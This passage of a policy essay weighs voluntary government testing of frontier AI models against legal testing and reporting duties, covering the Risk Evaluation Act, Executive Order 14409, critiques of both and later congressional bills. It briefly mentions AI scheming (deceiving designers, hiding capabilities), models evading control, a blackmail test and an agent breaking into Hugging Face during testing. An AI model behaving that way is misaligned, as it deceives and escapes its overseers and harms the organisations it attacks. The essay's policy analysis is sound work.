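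Speed is a weaker argument for partnership. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about the flaws, but its engineers would have had the same reason to hurry if the law had required the test. Partnership saved time at the start because neither side had to wait for Congress. However, officials could rewrite the arrangement just as quickly, as Lutnick did in June 2025.

Supporters of partnership also argue that the government can share secret information only with people it trusts. Some work does need both sides to be willing. In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to search highly sensitive government systems for weaknesses, and that the model had found some within hours. Building the nuclear classifier took the same kind of cooperation. But NNSA's red-teaming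 mainly needs a model and a secure place to run it, and a statute could require a company to provide both. Secrecy is a good reason to have government testers, whether testing is voluntary or required.

Supporters of a duty would find the shortage of those testers the hardest objection to answer. The Center completed about two evaluations a month on $10 million a year. In 2025 Anthropic alone reported on new models in February, May, September and November, and on an update in the summer. A mandatory 30-day review of each would have kept one of the company's models under government review for up to 150 days of the year. Congress could pay for more testers, but recruiting them would still be difficult. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have provided $300 million over three years for the Center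 to evaluate frontier models, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*. Spread evenly, that is ten times the Center's present budget.

The evidence from 2025 isn't enough to tell whether a legal duty would slow innovation. Developers already tested models before release, so a duty would mainly add waiting time and paperwork. The export controls of June 2026 also delayed Anthropic without such a law.

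### The case for a duty

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national-security oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He thinks outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the Center to lead the development of mandatory requirements and Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department, the Miami Herald reported in May 2026. The group also proposed making passing a review a condition of winning government contracts, which would not require a new crime or fine.

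The 2025 record best supports the claim about coverage. Two developers had agreements, and the government had no standing access to anyone else's unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service makes the same criticism of the 2024 agreements and adds that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

There is less evidence that developers need to face consequences for ignoring a finding. No published case from 2025 involves an American developer ignoring a serious government warning, and most cases the companies described ended in fixes. But outsiders would be unlikely to know about an exception, because the Center published no results for unreleased American models. A legal duty would guard against the risk that a company that had fixed small flaws would ignore a finding that threatened a major launch.

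A legal duty to test and report would not by itself ensure accountability to the public. Officials could classify every finding they received, and the public would then know as little as it did about NNSA's tests of Claude. The law would also have to require publication.

A reporting duty would be more likely to survive political disputes if Congress created it by statute. Biden created his by executive order, and Trump ended it on his first day, while the voluntary agreements outlived the change of president. Trump would have needed Congress to repeal a statute, though he could still have enforced it weakly or replaced the people in charge. A statute therefore offers some protection against a hostile administration and much less against a neglectful one.

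### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the main federal alternative, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden had used the same threshold, but the bill omits his lower one for models trained on biological data.

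Every developer of such a system would have to take part. On request, it would also have to give the Energy Secretary whatever the programme needed, which might include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights
- the software that runs it
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

Nobody could release a covered system without complying, even by publishing it for anyone to download. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

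The department would offer classified tests by red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards and licensing. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

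The ban applies only to companies that refuse the test, not to those that do badly in it. If the chatbot in the nerve-agent example gave the department's chemists excellent advice, its developer could accept the report and release the model the next day. The company also wouldn't have to volunteer its own chemists' results, although the Secretary could presumably ask for them. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), one commentator's blog post, acknowledges that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers. But it calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because it penalizes companies for withholding information, and expects it to grow into active regulation. That seems a fair prediction, since the senators wanted the tests to inform a permanent system.

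The programme would have given findings about misalignment a federal recipient. It would have collected data on "scheming behavior", defined as a system deceiving its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities. It would also have covered loss of control, which includes a system pursuing goals its designers did not intend. The definition of loss of control is very loose, because it also covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", such as a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200.

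The Energy Department is a sensible choice for nuclear weapons because its staff can compare a model's answers with Restricted Data. It is less suited to cyberattacks or the "significant erosion" of healthy labor markets, both of which are also on the bill's list. The weapons provision is oddly narrow, too. It covers the risk that a hostile foreign power, a listed foreign terrorist group or some other enemy of the US government could turn a system into a weapon, so it might not cover a lone poisoner with a private grudge.

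Collecting the weights of every leading American model would also create an attractive target for spies. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar worry about the 2026 order, under which the government holds much less. The senators provided no new money for the department to protect what it collected or to hire testers.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it. *S. 2938* (2025), a page on the bill tracker LegisLetter, listed no later action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

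### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

Trump chose a middle course in 2026, after Mythos had made officials more worried about cyberattacks. He planned to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The earlier version would reportedly have given the government 90 days with a model, according to TechTarget. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, sets the limit at 30 days.

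Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to design the process with other agencies. It has four main parts:

1. The agencies build a classified set of tests of models' cyber abilities and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing reaches that level.
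3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get access, which could be weeks before the public gets the model. JURIST and the Associated Press both described the period as ending at public release.

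Every step is optional for the developer, and the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The government must protect what it receives, under conditions covering confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk. But the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that has given the NSA its model for 30 days has no assurance that another part of the government will accept the result.

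The Center had early access to ChatGPT Agent in 2025, so the order was not the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, although the law firm Ropes & Gray calls it that in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order did shift authority towards the NSA, giving the Commerce Department only a consulting role in the section on frontier models. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the company with the nerve-agent result would have nothing to submit under it and would still depend on an agreement with the Center.

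A White House official said that the agencies had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House had still not published the framework in September, so outsiders can't compare it with the order. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

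The process may not feel voluntary for some companies. TechTarget suggested that taking part might be an unofficial requirement for businesses with federal contracts. If so, the government would be applying something like the contract condition that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, but without a published standard for passing.

### The Federation of American Scientists' criticisms

In October 2026, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu proposed fixes to the order. She mainly objects that the NSA's director sets the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. She also objects that there are no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although partners get early access to the most capable models.

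Liu wants the Defense Department to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the standards. These centres have secure facilities and already work with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

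She accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have the contracts and staff. Her plan also largely avoids an objection officials might raise, that publishing the tests would show attackers what the NSA can detect. Cleared assessors can review a secret benchmark, and a list of qualifications for a power company or hospital need not reveal anything about the tests. A more serious weakness is that the Defense Department both sponsors the centres she names and oversees the NSA, so although the centres would be independent of the developers, they would be much less independent of the agency whose work they were checking.

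Liu keeps the process voluntary, so better checks would not affect a developer that doesn't take part. BGR defends the order but calls a voluntary framework only "a workable starting point".

Garcia and Siegel Singh go further in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They argue that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from evaluators they choose. That is too strong, because the British and American institutes tested several models and safeguards in 2025. But the companies published most of the detail about those tests, so the claim is much closer to the truth about the evidence the public can see. The paper proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an opt-in industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Developers could then no longer pick lenient auditors, but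 they could presumably decline to opt in.

### What Congress has proposed since the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins from January as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most of the proposals that followed revise bills from the summer, after AI agents had broken into real organisations.

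Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA their models, and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before a first release or after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That exception would protect against understaffed testers holding up the industry, but it also means that an underfunded NSA could let a dangerous model through by being late. The NSA would review chemical and biological capabilities as well as cyber ones, and would presumably have to borrow most of the scientists it needed.

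Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies more on private auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the version they introduced in July would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model and tell a new Commerce Department official about critical safety incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, even from models they use only internally. The largest developers, roughly five companies according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, would need a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

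The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and in court. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. No other federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but one might still get around that clause by citing a different ground, such as export control.

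Trahan released an outline of a stronger version on 19 November, but no bill text yet. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that it would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not signed on. The July version would bar states from imposing new duties of this kind, whereas Trahan's would override only weaker state laws.

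In October, Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relayed a Politico report. Under the proposal, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting who can shut down its models. Still, the draft is evidence that a developer with long experience of the voluntary channel does not consider a legal duty unworkable.

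The proposals would treat the nerve-agent finding very differently:

| Proposal | Must the company report it? | Who would check it? | Could the government stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Only if the Energy Secretary asked | Energy Department | Only if the company refused to take part |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Nobody, since the order covers only cyber | No |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, with its other safety tests | NSA | Yes, unless the NSA missed its deadline |
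| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, if the company and the risk are large enough | A private verifier, for the largest companies | Yes, by a temporary order |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably, through its transparency rules | Private evaluators | Apparently not |

The last entry follows from Politico's account of the draft, in which a judge could act on biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. That list does not include chemical or nuclear weapons.

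The proposed reporting duties would also miss some cases of misalignment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that deceives its developer counts as a critical safety incident only outside a designed evaluation, which would exclude Anthropic's blackmail test. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and would let the department order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill leaves out incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The breach that preceded the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

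Lieu wants his bill passed before the session ends in January, but of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump is in the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

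The president might not veto a narrow bill. Bullock noted that senior officials, after months of dismissing the risks, had by June talked about balancing innovation and safety, and had even considered a mandatory process like the Food and Drug Administration's. Congress would also have to decide whether developers report to the Energy Department, the NSA, Commerce or Homeland Security. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying in November against a single House panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions.
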